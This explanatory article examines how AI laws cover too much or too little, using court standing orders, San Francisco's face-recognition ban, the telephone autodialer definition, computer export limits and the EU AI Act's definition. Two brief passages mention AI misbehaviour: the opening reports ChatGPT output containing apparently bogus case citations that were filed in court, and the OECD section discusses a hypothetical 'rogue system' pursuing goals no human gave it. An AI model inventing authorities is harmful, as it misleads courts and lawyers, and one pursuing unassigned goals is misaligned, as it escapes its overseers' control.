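# Overbreadth and underbreadth in AI law: how rules aimed at one technology reach others

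## What does it mean for a law to cover too much or too little?

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) must specify which systems it covers. Lawmakers have done this by defining AI, listing risky uses, counting the computation that went into a model, and describing the kind of conversation a chatbot holds. With any of these methods, the law can cover tools that nobody meant to regulate or miss the tools that prompted it. Laws had this problem before computers existed, but the label "AI" makes it worse. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) noted that people use the term for systems that play games, write text, fake videos and diagnose eye disease, and that these carry very different risks.

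A court order from Pennsylvania shows how a rule can cover too much. In May 2023 the press reported that lawyers in New York had filed papers citing six apparently bogus court decisions, after one of them did the research with ChatGPT. Judges elsewhere responded within days with standing orders, which are rules a judge sets for his or her own cases. Baylson (2023), in *Standing Order Re*, required anyone who had used AI "in any way" in preparing a filing to disclose it and to certify that every citation had been checked for accuracy. But many lawyers run their drafts through Grammarly, which corrects spelling and style, or search legal databases that use AI to interpret a question. The order's wording would seem to require them to disclose both uses. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in the journal *Judicature*, raised both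 cases and said the database searches posed no risk of fake citations.

This is *overbreadth*, where a rule covers systems that do not pose the risk its drafters meant to address. *Underbreadth* is where a rule misses systems that do pose that risk. Legal writers more often say "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive". One rule can have both faults. Baylson's order requires filers to certify their citations only if they used AI, so it does not cover a lawyer who copies a fictitious case from someone else's brief, although the general rules on signing court papers still apply.

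Whether a law covers too much or too little depends on its purpose. If the judge had wanted to learn how widely lawyers use AI, "in any way" would have been the right phrase. People who disagree about whether a law is too broad are often disagreeing about what it is for. The *overbreadth doctrine* in US constitutional law is a separate test, under which courts can strike down a law for restricting too much protected speech. It matters here mainly for deepfake laws.

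### Definition, trigger and exclusion

A law's *scope clause* sets out what the law covers. The definition names a class of systems. The *trigger* is the additional fact, such as use or size, that puts a system in that class under a duty. An *exclusion* leaves out a type of system or use that fits the definition.

Scott (2025), a federal judge on the same court as Baylson, defined AI more narrowly in *Standing Order Re* and limited when the order applies. Another federal judge, Boyko, went beyond requiring disclosure in *Court’s Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* and banned AI, but exempted search engines.

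| Order | Definition | Trigger | Exclusion | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baylson | "Artificial Intelligence", not further defined | Any use in preparing a filing | None | Disclose use and certify citations |
| Scott | Generative AI, including any program that uses machine learning to create new content | Use in a citation of legal authority | None | Disclose use, name the program and certify citations |
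| Boyko | "Artificial Intelligence", not further defined | Any use in preparing a filing | Information from legal and internet search engines | Do not use it |

Baylson's wording requires the lawyer with Grammarly to disclose its use. Boyko's wording appears to forbid the program altogether because Grammarly is not a search engine, even though the order's title mentions only generative AI. The lawyer has no obligation under Scott's order, because the program did not help with a citation.

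The difference comes mostly from the trigger. If Baylson had kept the word "AI" and adopted Scott's trigger, a spelling corrector would still count as AI, but using one would have no legal consequence. A broad definition does little harm when the trigger is narrow. Schuett read the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act this way, saying that its definition of AI was an "empty shell" and that the annexes listing technical approaches and high-risk uses determined what the law covered.

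But a narrow trigger can leave gaps. Scott's order covers citations of legal authority, so it misses a program that invents a page of witness testimony. Baylson's certification also covers citations of the record and would catch it. Exclusions can create gaps too. The *Judicature* article predicted in 2023 that most search engines would soon have language models built in, and an answer written by such a model at the top of a results page is arguably "information gathered from" a search engine. The exclusion that exempts an ordinary Google search may then also exempt the kind of generated text that caused the trouble.

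How much a law covers can depend on several of its parts read together. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed Rule 707, on "machine-generated evidence", for the US federal courts. The rule applies when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and the same content would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The court may then admit the evidence only if it meets the requirements of Rule 702, the existing rule on experts. The output of "simple scientific instruments" is exempt.

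Most of the criticism concerned the definition. The American Association for Justice (2026) objected that the committee seemed concerned with machine learning but chose a term that covers far more. The legal news site Above the Law pointed out that calculators and spreadsheets are machines that generate numbers. The trigger partly answers these objections, because a witness who adds up a column of figures is not normally giving expert testimony. A calculator's total therefore stays outside the rule however broad the definition is, but a spreadsheet that projects a company's lost profits over ten years is probably covered.

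Covering the spreadsheet is overbroad if the rule's target is machine learning. But the committee described its target as output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it and that is offered without an expert, and the spreadsheet fits that description well. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) shared the worry about unreliable data reaching the court through a lay witness who merely operates the machine, though it too thought the term was poorly suited to the committee's concerns about AI.

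Critics also widely considered the exclusion unnecessary and vague, and committee leaders were receptive to deleting it, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would move some of the narrowing from the exclusion into the definition. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that the judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules had stalled, partly over how to define AI, and that officials were moving closer to shelving it.

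### Proxies, rules and standards

Lawmakers could avoid some of this trouble by regulating the risk itself, but they seldom do because nobody can measure a system's risk in advance. Instead they use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gave the example of the driving age. The rule is meant to limit driving to responsible people, but age is easier to check at a licensing counter than responsibility, so the law sets the minimum age at sixteen. Everyone involved knows that this admits some reckless adults and excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds.

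According to Schauer, every rule is a generalization of this kind that fits its justification imperfectly. It works as a rule only to the extent that officials follow its words even when its justification would support a different result. An official who set the age limit aside for each mature fifteen-year-old would be treating it as a rule of thumb. That would correct the misfit in each case, but nobody could then rely on the age limit.

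A legislature can choose how much of this misfit to accept. Schauer contrasted a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". The speed limit is a *rule* in the strict sense, and the instruction is a *standard*. The standard tracks its purpose closely because the officer can consider the rain and the traffic, but a driver cannot know beforehand what the officer will think. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterward from whoever judges the case. Kaplow also separated timing from complexity. A speed limit with different figures for trucks, rain and school zones is still a rule, and it fits better than a single number but takes longer to write and is harder to remember.

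Unclear wording is a different fault from overbreadth, and a debate between two legal philosophers helps distinguish the two. In a 1957 lecture, H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the uncertain ones its penumbra. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount in the park as a war memorial. He argued that nobody could say whether the rule applied to the truck without asking what the rule was for.

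Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thought Fuller made the point better with another example, in which a traveler nods off while waiting for a late train in a station that bans sleeping. A truck on a pedestal is perhaps no longer a vehicle, but the traveler is certainly asleep. The rule clearly applies, yet the result is silly because the rule was meant to stop people from living in the station. Defining sleep more precisely would not help. Similarly, a sharper definition of AI can settle borderline questions, such as whether a spelling corrector counts, without making the law fit its purpose any better.

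Officials also find overbreadth easier to correct than underbreadth. Schauer observed that police officers and judges appear to claim less power when they decline to apply a rule than when they stretch it. Similarly, a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to claim less power when it admits a well-behaved guide dog than when it uses the sign to turn away a bear. Schauer added that the comparison depends on whether one thinks it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. If the observation holds, officials can sometimes soften overbreadth in enforcement, while underbreadth tends to last until the legislature amends the text. That gives drafters a reason to err on the broad side, but businesses under the law still have to plan around its text and cannot count on leniency.

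### Six requirements that conflict

Schuett, a legal scholar, drew up a list of what a legal definition should achieve, based on EU and US legal principles and on good legislative practice:

- **Over-inclusiveness:** it should leave out cases that need no regulation, given the law's aim.
- **Under-inclusiveness:** it should take in every case that the law ought to reach.
- **Precision:** it should be possible to tell clearly whether a case falls under it.
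- **Understandability:** people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply it.
- **Practicability:** deciding a case should take little effort and only information that people typically have.
- **Flexibility:** it should survive technical progress without constant amendment.

The requirements for a good legal definition are each reasonable, but they can conflict. A law against biased hiring software might define its target by technique, as software built with supervised learning, which means training a program on labeled examples. This definition is precise and practicable because a developer can quickly check whether it applies. But it also covers a program that sorts holiday photos, if it was built the same way, and it misses hiring tools built in other ways. Schuett pointed out that adding more techniques closes some of those gaps but brings in more harmless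 software. Describing the technique more loosely makes the definition more likely to last but less precise.

The drafters could instead define the target by use, as software that selects employees, which would exclude the photo sorter. But the law would then impose the same duties for a simple statistical formula as for a trained model, although Schuett thought the two pose different risks, and it would miss uses that nobody has thought of yet. Alternatively, the law could cover "software that discriminates unlawfully in hiring", which matches the purpose almost perfectly. But no company would know whether it was covered until someone had tested its software, so the definition would not be practicable.

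Schuett rated three types of definition, based on technique, use and capability, against the six requirements. Every type failed on under-inclusiveness, so none met all six. Schuett favored combining the types, but called the ratings subjective and conceded that a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement was a simplification. A drafter also needs to know how much overbreadth is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of underbreadth.

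### Putting numbers on the trade

In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 systems on a market are harmful, and a legislature is choosing between two scope clauses.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 240 | 60 |
| Harmful systems covered | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless systems burdened | 200 | 30 |
| Harmful systems missed | 10 | 20 |

Each rule is both overbroad and underbroad. Let *B* be the burden that the law's duties place on one harmless system, and *M* the harm from missing one harmful system, measured in the same units. Assume that the duties prevent the harm wherever they apply. The total burden and harm is then 200*B* + 10*M* under the broad rule and 30*B* + 20*M* under the narrow rule. The broad rule has the lower total when 10*M* is greater than 170*B*, that is, when the harm from a missed system is more than 17 times the burden on a harmless one.

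The answer changes if the alternative is no law at all, which costs 50*M*. The broad rule costs less than that when *M* is more than 5 times *B*. At a ratio of 10, with *M* at $100,000 and *B* at $10,000, the total is $5 million for no law, $3 million for the broad rule and $2.3 million for the narrow rule. Supporters who say the broad rule is much better than nothing and opponents who say it is worse than the narrow rule are then both right.

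The burden *B* depends on the duty, so scope and duty need to be drafted together. If the $10,000 is the price of an audit and a $500 notice would prevent the harm equally well, requiring the notice instead raises the ratio to 200, and the broad rule is clearly better. In practice, a notice will often prevent less harm than an audit, which also reduces the value of covering a harmful system. Requiring a sentence of disclosure in a court filing is a light enough burden to justify a good deal of overbreadth, but a ban backed by sanctions is much harder to justify under the same definition. A real legislature would also have to estimate the counts in the table, starting with how many of the 1,000 systems are harmful.

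## What went wrong when earlier laws named a technology?

A legislature that cannot count the harmless systems a law will cover may discover them only after it has passed. This happened with three earlier US laws, on face recognition, automatic telephone dialing and exports of powerful computers. Each law named a technology to stop a particular abuse, and turned out to cover ordinary phones or desktop computers.

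### San Francisco's ban on face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. The Board of Supervisors declared in the *Administrative Code* (2019) that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's "ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". The ban made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" any face recognition technology, which it defined as an automated or semi-automated process that helps in "identifying or verifying" a person by their face.

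When San Francisco departments reviewed the surveillance equipment they already owned, they found that the city's facial recognition ban also covered their city-issued iPhones. The phones had Face ID, which unlocks a phone by comparing the face in front of it with a stored record of the owner's. Lee Hepner, an aide to the supervisor who led the ban, told Wired that the phones were now illegal even with the feature turned off, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*.

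The word "verifying" brought Face ID into the definition, because the program verifies that the person holding the phone is its owner, even though it does not look for a stranger among thousands of faces. The verbs "obtain" and "retain" made possession enough for a violation, even with the feature switched off. The ordinance excluded telephones and other common office hardware from its definition of "surveillance technology", but this exclusion did not limit the ban. The ban applied to face recognition technology, which had its own definition, and it opened with the words "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

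Banning possession did have a benefit. In January 2019, San Francisco police started a 90-day test of a system that searched mug shots by face, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*. They disabled access when the test ended but dismantled the servers only when the ban took effect in July. A ban on use alone would have let them keep the system idle, and outsiders can check whether an agency owns such a system more easily than whether anyone has run a search on it. Treating possession as a proxy for use worked well for a mug-shot search system, which has no other function, but badly for a phone, which has many.

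In December 2019 the supervisors voted 11–0 to amend the ban. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' amended *Administrative Code* (2019), a department may possess a device with built-in face recognition on four conditions:

- The manufacturer installed the feature as standard, and the department needs the device's other functions for essential city work.
- The department did not acquire the device for its face recognition.
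- The feature cannot be deleted.
- The department does not use it.

Before buying such a device, the city must also find in writing that no version without the feature is available. Departments that have one must certify each year that they comply, and nobody can sue over a violation that the city corrects within 30 days of receiving notice. Hepner told Smart Cities Dive that the amendment was also a message to manufacturers that the city would buy a device without face recognition if they made one.

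The amendment relaxed the ban on possession but kept the definition. Employees may carry the iPhones but must unlock them with a passcode. Engadget noted that Face ID is a security measure that works only on the device, and that the ban was mainly about surveillance. The rule is still overbroad for that purpose.

Critics worried more about underbreadth. SlashGear's *iPhone Exemption In San Francisco Face Recognition Ban Opens Can Of Worms* argued that the police could claim essential uses and a lack of alternatives for other surveillance equipment too. Techdirt warned that such terms can be read more broadly after a mass tragedy or a rise in violent crime. The final text addresses much of this concern. The police could buy a camera with built-in face recognition on those grounds, but they could not use the feature, and the supervisors would still have to approve a policy for the camera itself.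 The supervisors had also closed a wider gap before the vote. A November committee draft of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) would have let departments acquire "Face Recognition Technology" after making the written findings, while the final version refers only to products that include it.

Somebody could still turn the feature on. The ordinance relies on departments to certify their own compliance, and the San Francisco Controller's Office found in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) that the city had assigned nobody to monitor compliance with several parts of the law. Two other exemptions, unrelated to the iPhone amendment, leave larger gaps. The 2019 ordinance already let the district attorney and the sheriff exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations, and both have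 face recognition software. In 2024 voters also exempted police drones used in vehicle pursuits, and these drones may include face recognition.

### The autodialer

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to curb unwanted telemarketing. With a few exceptions, the act bans calls to cell phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Anyone called in violation of the ban can sue for at least $500 per call. The act defines an autodialer as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. A number generator makes up numbers at random or by counting upward, so a telemarketer using one needs no list of customers. Dialing these numbers can also ring emergency lines, or several lines of one business at once, and the act specifically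 addresses both problems.

Telemarketers later turned to predictive dialers, which call people from a list and estimate when a sales agent will be free. At least some of these cannot generate numbers, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which implements the act, ruled in 2003 that they counted as autodialers anyway. In 2015 it went further and made the definition overbroad by reading "capacity" to include features that a user could add "through software changes or updates". The FCC was trying to fix an underbroad definition, and argued that on a narrower reading "little or no modern dialing equipment would fit the statutory definition".

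A federal appeals court set aside this FCC reading in 2018. In *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*, Judge Srinivasan reasoned that if a phone's capacity includes whatever an app could add, every smartphone is already an autodialer, because an app can turn any smartphone into one. Under the FCC's reading, he wrote, a woman who got a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted an invitation to a party would apparently break federal law. Congress had been concerned with some 30,000 businesses and 300,000 telemarketers, but the FCC's reading would have restricted hundreds of millions of everyday callers.

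This result also depended on how the FCC read the act's ban on making a call "using" an autodialer. The FCC applied the ban to any call from a device that qualified as an autodialer, even if the caller never used the autodialing features. A dissenting commissioner thought the ban applied only when those features placed the call. Srinivasan observed that under this reading the broad definition would have mattered much less in practice, because ordinary smartphone calls would be legal. But the companies suing the FCC had not challenged it on this point, so the court left it undecided.

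The court also faulted the FCC for giving two answers on whether an autodialer must be able to generate numbers. Other appeals courts then disagreed on the question, and the Supreme Court settled it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but kept getting texts from the company warning that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to numbers in a database and did not generate numbers itself. Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator modifies only "produce", so any equipment that can store numbers and dial them automatically is an autodialer. Facebook argued that the phrase modifies "store" as well.

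The Court sided unanimously with Facebook. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* explained that Justice Sotomayor's opinion relied on a rule of grammar that a modifier at the end of a parallel list normally applies to the whole list. Sotomayor also wrote that Duguid's reading would take "a chainsaw" to problems for which Congress "meant to use a scalpel". It would cover virtually all modern cell phones, and their owners could be liable for speed dialing or sending an automatic text reply.

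Duguid argued that storing numbers with a number generator makes no sense, and that Facebook's reading would tie the law to an obsolete device and unleash a "torrent of robocalls". Sotomayor acknowledged that the number generator, and perhaps the act itself, might be "senescent", but wrote that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress. The act still bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, which limits the damage, but its autodialer ban doesn't cover predictive dialing, which Shanor described as the dominant technology by then.

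Neither reading fits the purpose well, since one covers ordinary phones and the other misses the equipment that telemarketers use. The dissenting commissioner's trigger would have only partly fixed Duguid's reading. A party invitation typed by hand would be legal, but an automatic reply that says "I'm driving" would still be covered, because it uses a phone's ability to send messages to stored numbers by itself. To distinguish that reply from a sales campaign, Congress would have to mention something closer to the harm, such as the volume of calls or their commercial purpose. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021), warned lawmakers that a definition tied to a specific technology may need amending each time callers adopt a new one. It added that the Supreme Court had not decided what "capacity" means.

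### Exports of powerful computers

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to develop nuclear weapons and military aircraft. It measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), cautioned that this figure does not show how a machine performs on a particular application. The rules sorted countries into four tiers. In Tier 3, which had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, a military buyer needed a license for a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and a civilian buyer for one above 7,000.

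Sellers had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997, exporters shipped several high-performance computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of proposed sales to countries of concern, so that officials could decide whether a license was needed. It also provided for a 180-day review before certain increases in the limits took effect.

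Meanwhile, chips kept getting faster. When President Clinton announced higher limits on July 1, 1999, a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose to 12,300 immediately. The military limit was to rise from 2,000 to 6,500, but the chair of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing explained that Congress first had until January 23, 2000, to review the change.

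Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999, during the wait. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*, so a desktop computer on general sale was above the old limit. Apple used this in an advertisement saying that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. TechJunkie called that misleading, because the export law also covered civilian goods that could add to a country's military potential.

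Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* also overstates the rule by describing a ban on sales to 50 countries. Military buyers in Tier 3 countries needed a license. Civilian sales there required advance notice because the machine was well below the civilian license limit, but officials could still demand a license after receiving the notice.

The government had to keep raising the limits. GAO (2000) counted four revisions between 1993 and February 2000, and three more followed. The limit for countries such as Russia and China rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. It reached 190,000 in January 2002 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002), 95 times the limit that had covered the Power Mac. Five of the seven revisions came within about 30 months. By 2006 the government had also replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops.

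A limit on each machine can also miss the risk from linked machines. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that a high-performance computer can be a cluster of easily available personal computers. Three Pentium III machines at 1,300 MTOPS each, all below the limit, add up on paper to 3,900 MTOPS, more than the Power Mac. Linked machines lose some of that speed in practice, but a weapons laboratory could make up for the loss by buying more.

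The government raised the limits largely because ordinary computers had passed them. White House Chief of Staff John Podesta spoke of "the practical impossibility of controlling" microprocessors that sell in the hundreds of thousands each month. That was a reasonable ground for an increase, since a restriction does little good if the buyer can easily get the same chip elsewhere. But the limits increasingly tracked what was on the market, even though a computer rated at 5,000 MTOPS was as useful for weapons research after an increase as before it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the government had not clearly said which security interests it was protecting at each performance level, so nobody could say how overbroad the limit was at a given moment.

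An automatic formula would have avoided the repeated revisions, but the Defense Department rejected one. A formula tied to consumer chips would have kept desktop computers out of the rules, but it would also have let military buyers get faster machines every year, even if no one had judged that safe.

San Francisco treated possessing a technology as using it, the FCC treated what a phone could do as what it did, and export officials relied on a fixed limit that technical progress overtook. Today's limits on training computation carry the same risk. How long each mistake lasted depended partly on who could change the text. San Francisco's supervisors amended their own ban within seven months. The president could raise the export limits, but some increases had to wait for Congress. The FCC and the courts could only reinterpret a definition from 1991, and thirty years later the Supreme Court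 left the problem to Congress.

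## Can a legal definition separate AI from ordinary software?

The three older laws each named a technical feature that an engineer could identify, such as a number generator or a processing speed. Most AI laws start with a definition of AI, which has to exclude calculators, spreadsheets and billing programs. The definition lawmakers most often borrow is broad enough to cover a thermostat. The European Union (EU) has tried to narrow it, but its guidance has started a dispute over whether logistic regression, a statistical method banks have used for decades, counts as AI.

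### One hundred definitions

Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected one hundred AI policies from 62 countries and international bodies and counted how many used themes such as learning or autonomy to define AI. He found no definition in 32 of the policies. He also reported that a quarter of the jurisdictions use a definition that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator.

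That last figure is hard to check, because Weitzel coded the texts by himself and did not list the jurisdictions behind it. He also mixed binding laws with national strategies, international declarations and some bills, including a vetoed California bill. An overly broad definition in a national strategy burdens nobody, because the strategy imposes no duties. The survey is therefore better evidence of how drafters write than of how many laws are overbroad in practice.

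Sundials can meet these definitions of AI because each common element is easy to satisfy. Forty-eight policies specify what AI runs on, often a "machine-based" or "engineered" system. None of them defines a machine, and sundials are engineered in that people design them using principles of astronomy.

Autonomy or decision-making appears in 54 policies, more than any other element. The usual phrase is "varying levels of autonomy", which sets no minimum. In Weitzel's example, a user asks a computer to fill the screen with a picture of a dog, and the computer adjusts about two million pixels without further instructions. Nearly every program has autonomy in this sense.

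Forty-two policies mention outputs, typically predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Weitzel considered "content" too broad to exclude anything. "Recommendations" is narrower, but it does not separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. A program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend may recommend nothing, yet it can do far more harm than Netflix's film recommendations. Many texts add that the outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", but Weitzel could not think of a working machine that doesn't meet this condition.

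The word "system", found in 48 policies, causes a different problem because it doesn't make clear where a covered product ends. Suppose an app for hiring outdoor workers checks a weather app to estimate how many people it needs. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so if the two apps form one system, the heavier duties might extend to the weather app. Programmers also import libraries, ready-made code that strangers often write and maintain. Weitzel conceded that the boundary matters little unless one of the connected programs is high-risk. Even then, the weather app's developer would rarely have to comply, because the AI Act puts most of the duties on the company that markets the hiring app. That company must still work out how much of other people's software it has to account for.

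The last element, inference, appears in 31 policies, and none of them defines it. In computer science, to infer is to apply a model to known facts to get a new fact. That definition covers a chart that converts cups to liters, which uses a very small model (0.24 liters to a cup), and a sundial, which converts the angle of the sun into the hour. A definition that required conscious thought would exclude both, but there is no evidence that any machine would meet it.

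The AI Act tries to exclude such devices in recital 12. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law but are not binding in themselves. Under recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Weitzel called this incoherent. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that a machine that only reads and writes symbols on a paper tape can carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough tape. A large language model is therefore basic data processing repeated an enormous number of times.

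This argument defeats any definition based on the operations a computer performs, since a chatbot and a calculator both do arithmetic, but it doesn't defeat one based on where the program's rules came from. Recital 12 also contains a test of this second kind, excluding systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Programmers wrote the calculator's rules, whereas training produced the billions of numbers inside the chatbot.

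Weitzel concluded that both Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft are AI systems under the Act. He is probably right about Word, which predicts the end of a sentence with a statistical model, but probably wrong about Minecraft, which builds its landscapes from rules that programmers wrote. He also said that recital 12 exempts systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", but his appendix lists those words under a British bill on public authorities.

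### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first tried to define AI with a list. Its April 2021 proposal covered software built with any technique listed in an annex, if the software could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; methods that reason from logic or encoded knowledge; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimization.

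The third group drew the sharpest criticism. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, pointed out that a program that computes a mean would count as AI because it uses statistics. He had told committees of the German and French parliaments in 2021 that the proposal risked overregulation, and he warned of unforeseeable risks for every company that uses or develops software. The warning about every company was exaggerated, because the proposal attached its heavier duties to listed uses. But a company using a simple program for a listed use, such as credit scoring, had reason to worry.

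National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, removed the third group from the Commission's proposal in December 2022. The Council of the EU (2022) said it wanted clearer criteria for distinguishing AI from "simpler software systems". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU proposes amendments to draft AI Act* (2022), the Council's text also required a system to have "elements of autonomy" and let the Commission specify later what counted as a logic- or knowledge-based approach.

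Article 3(1) of the final Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The Act's definition does not list techniques, and the two groups of techniques that the Council had kept moved to recital 12.

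The OECD wrote its first definition of AI in 2019 and revised it in 2023. In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) compared both versions with a set of examples, some of which are plainly not AI. A thermostat fits both versions, and so does a steam engine governor, a mechanical device that keeps an engine's speed steady. The 2019 version was also underbroad because it mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it missed programs that generate text or pictures. The OECD added "content" to cover them.

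The revision also replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". Weitzel objected that the old phrase would exempt a rogue system from the law as soon as it pursued goals that no human had given it. He thought the new phrase had the same gap, because he took an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. The Commission reads the phrase more broadly and accepts that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, which would keep the rogue system covered.

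Both versions spread quickly. The 2019 wording is in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a Peruvian law. The revised wording is in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the law that Colorado passed in 2024 and later replaced, a Texas law and a bill that Brazil's Senate has approved. A Spanish decree of November 2023 setting up an AI testing program closely follows the Council's 2022 text, a draft the EU has since discarded, and keeps its two groups of techniques in the definition.

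Most of these lawmakers adopted the OECD's definition without adding anything like recital 12. Bezerra and colleagues rated the OECD and Brazilian definitions a "critical risk" for ordinary software and engineering, but gave the EU's a milder "revision needed" because recital 12 excludes works from other fields. A thermostat is therefore more clearly an AI system in Texas than in Germany, although its maker can still have no duties if the law imposes them only in narrow circumstances.

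Technical standards have their own definition of AI. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary from two international standards bodies, describes an AI system as an engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This definition does not mention inference, so it is even broader than the OECD's revised text. Other standards take their terms from ISO/IEC 22989, including ISO/IEC 42001, which companies use to organize how they manage AI. The US standards agency NIST combined the OECD and ISO wording in its risk framework, which refers to an "engineered or machine-based system". A 2023 Australian government paper used nearly the same words as the ISO standard but added "without explicit programming", which brings the definition closer to machine learning.

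### What the Commission leaves out

The AI Act requires the Commission to explain the definition. It published guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and the Commission intends them to "evolve over time", as Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) reported. The European Commission, in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), divided Article 3(1) into seven elements:

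1. **Machine-based:** the system must run on computation, which includes quantum computers and even biological ones.
2. **Autonomy:** it must have some independence from human involvement.
3. **Adaptiveness:** it may go on learning after deployment but need not.
4. **Objectives:** it must have goals, explicit or implicit.
5. **Inference:** it must infer from its input how to generate outputs.
6. **Outputs:** these include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
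7. **Influence:** the outputs can affect physical or virtual environments.

The first element excludes the sundial, which does not compute, but it does not exclude the calculator. Autonomy excludes very little, because the Commission counts a system as autonomous if it takes typed input and produces an output by itself. Adaptiveness is optional. Ordinary software also has goals, makes predictions and recommendations, and affects its surroundings. That leaves inference to separate AI from other software, and the Commission calls it a "key, indispensable condition".

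The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build a system, rather than the phase in which people use it. The question is then whether the developers used an AI technique. One kind is machine learning, as in a spam filter that learns from emails people have labeled as spam or not spam. The other kind draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, as early medical programs did when they applied doctors' rules to a patient's symptoms to make a diagnosis. This reading excludes the chart that converts cups to liters, because a person wrote down the conversion rate.

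The Commission then listed four groups of systems that may infer "in a narrow manner" but can still fall outside the definition.

| Group | Example | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimization | A model that speeds up the cloud physics in a weather simulation | It improves computing performance and does not adjust decisions "in an intelligent way" |
| Basic data processing | A database query for last month's customers, or a chart of sales by region | It follows fixed instructions or only describes data |
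| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax | It applies preset rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | A program that always predicts the historical average | A basic statistical rule achieves the same performance |

The second group is easy to classify, but the chess program is harder. Minimax looks several moves ahead and assumes that each player will make their best move. It scores the resulting positions with a formula, for example by counting pieces, and picks the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least damaging. People write both the formula and the procedure, so recital 12 seems to exclude the program. But minimax is a search method, and the Commission elsewhere lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

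Expert systems have the same problem. The Commission uses early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a leading example of AI, although experts supplied all their rules. It later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Reaching conclusions that nobody wrote down does not distinguish expert systems from minimax, which also finds moves that nobody wrote down. A developer of a rule-based program cannot tell from these passages whether the Act covers it.

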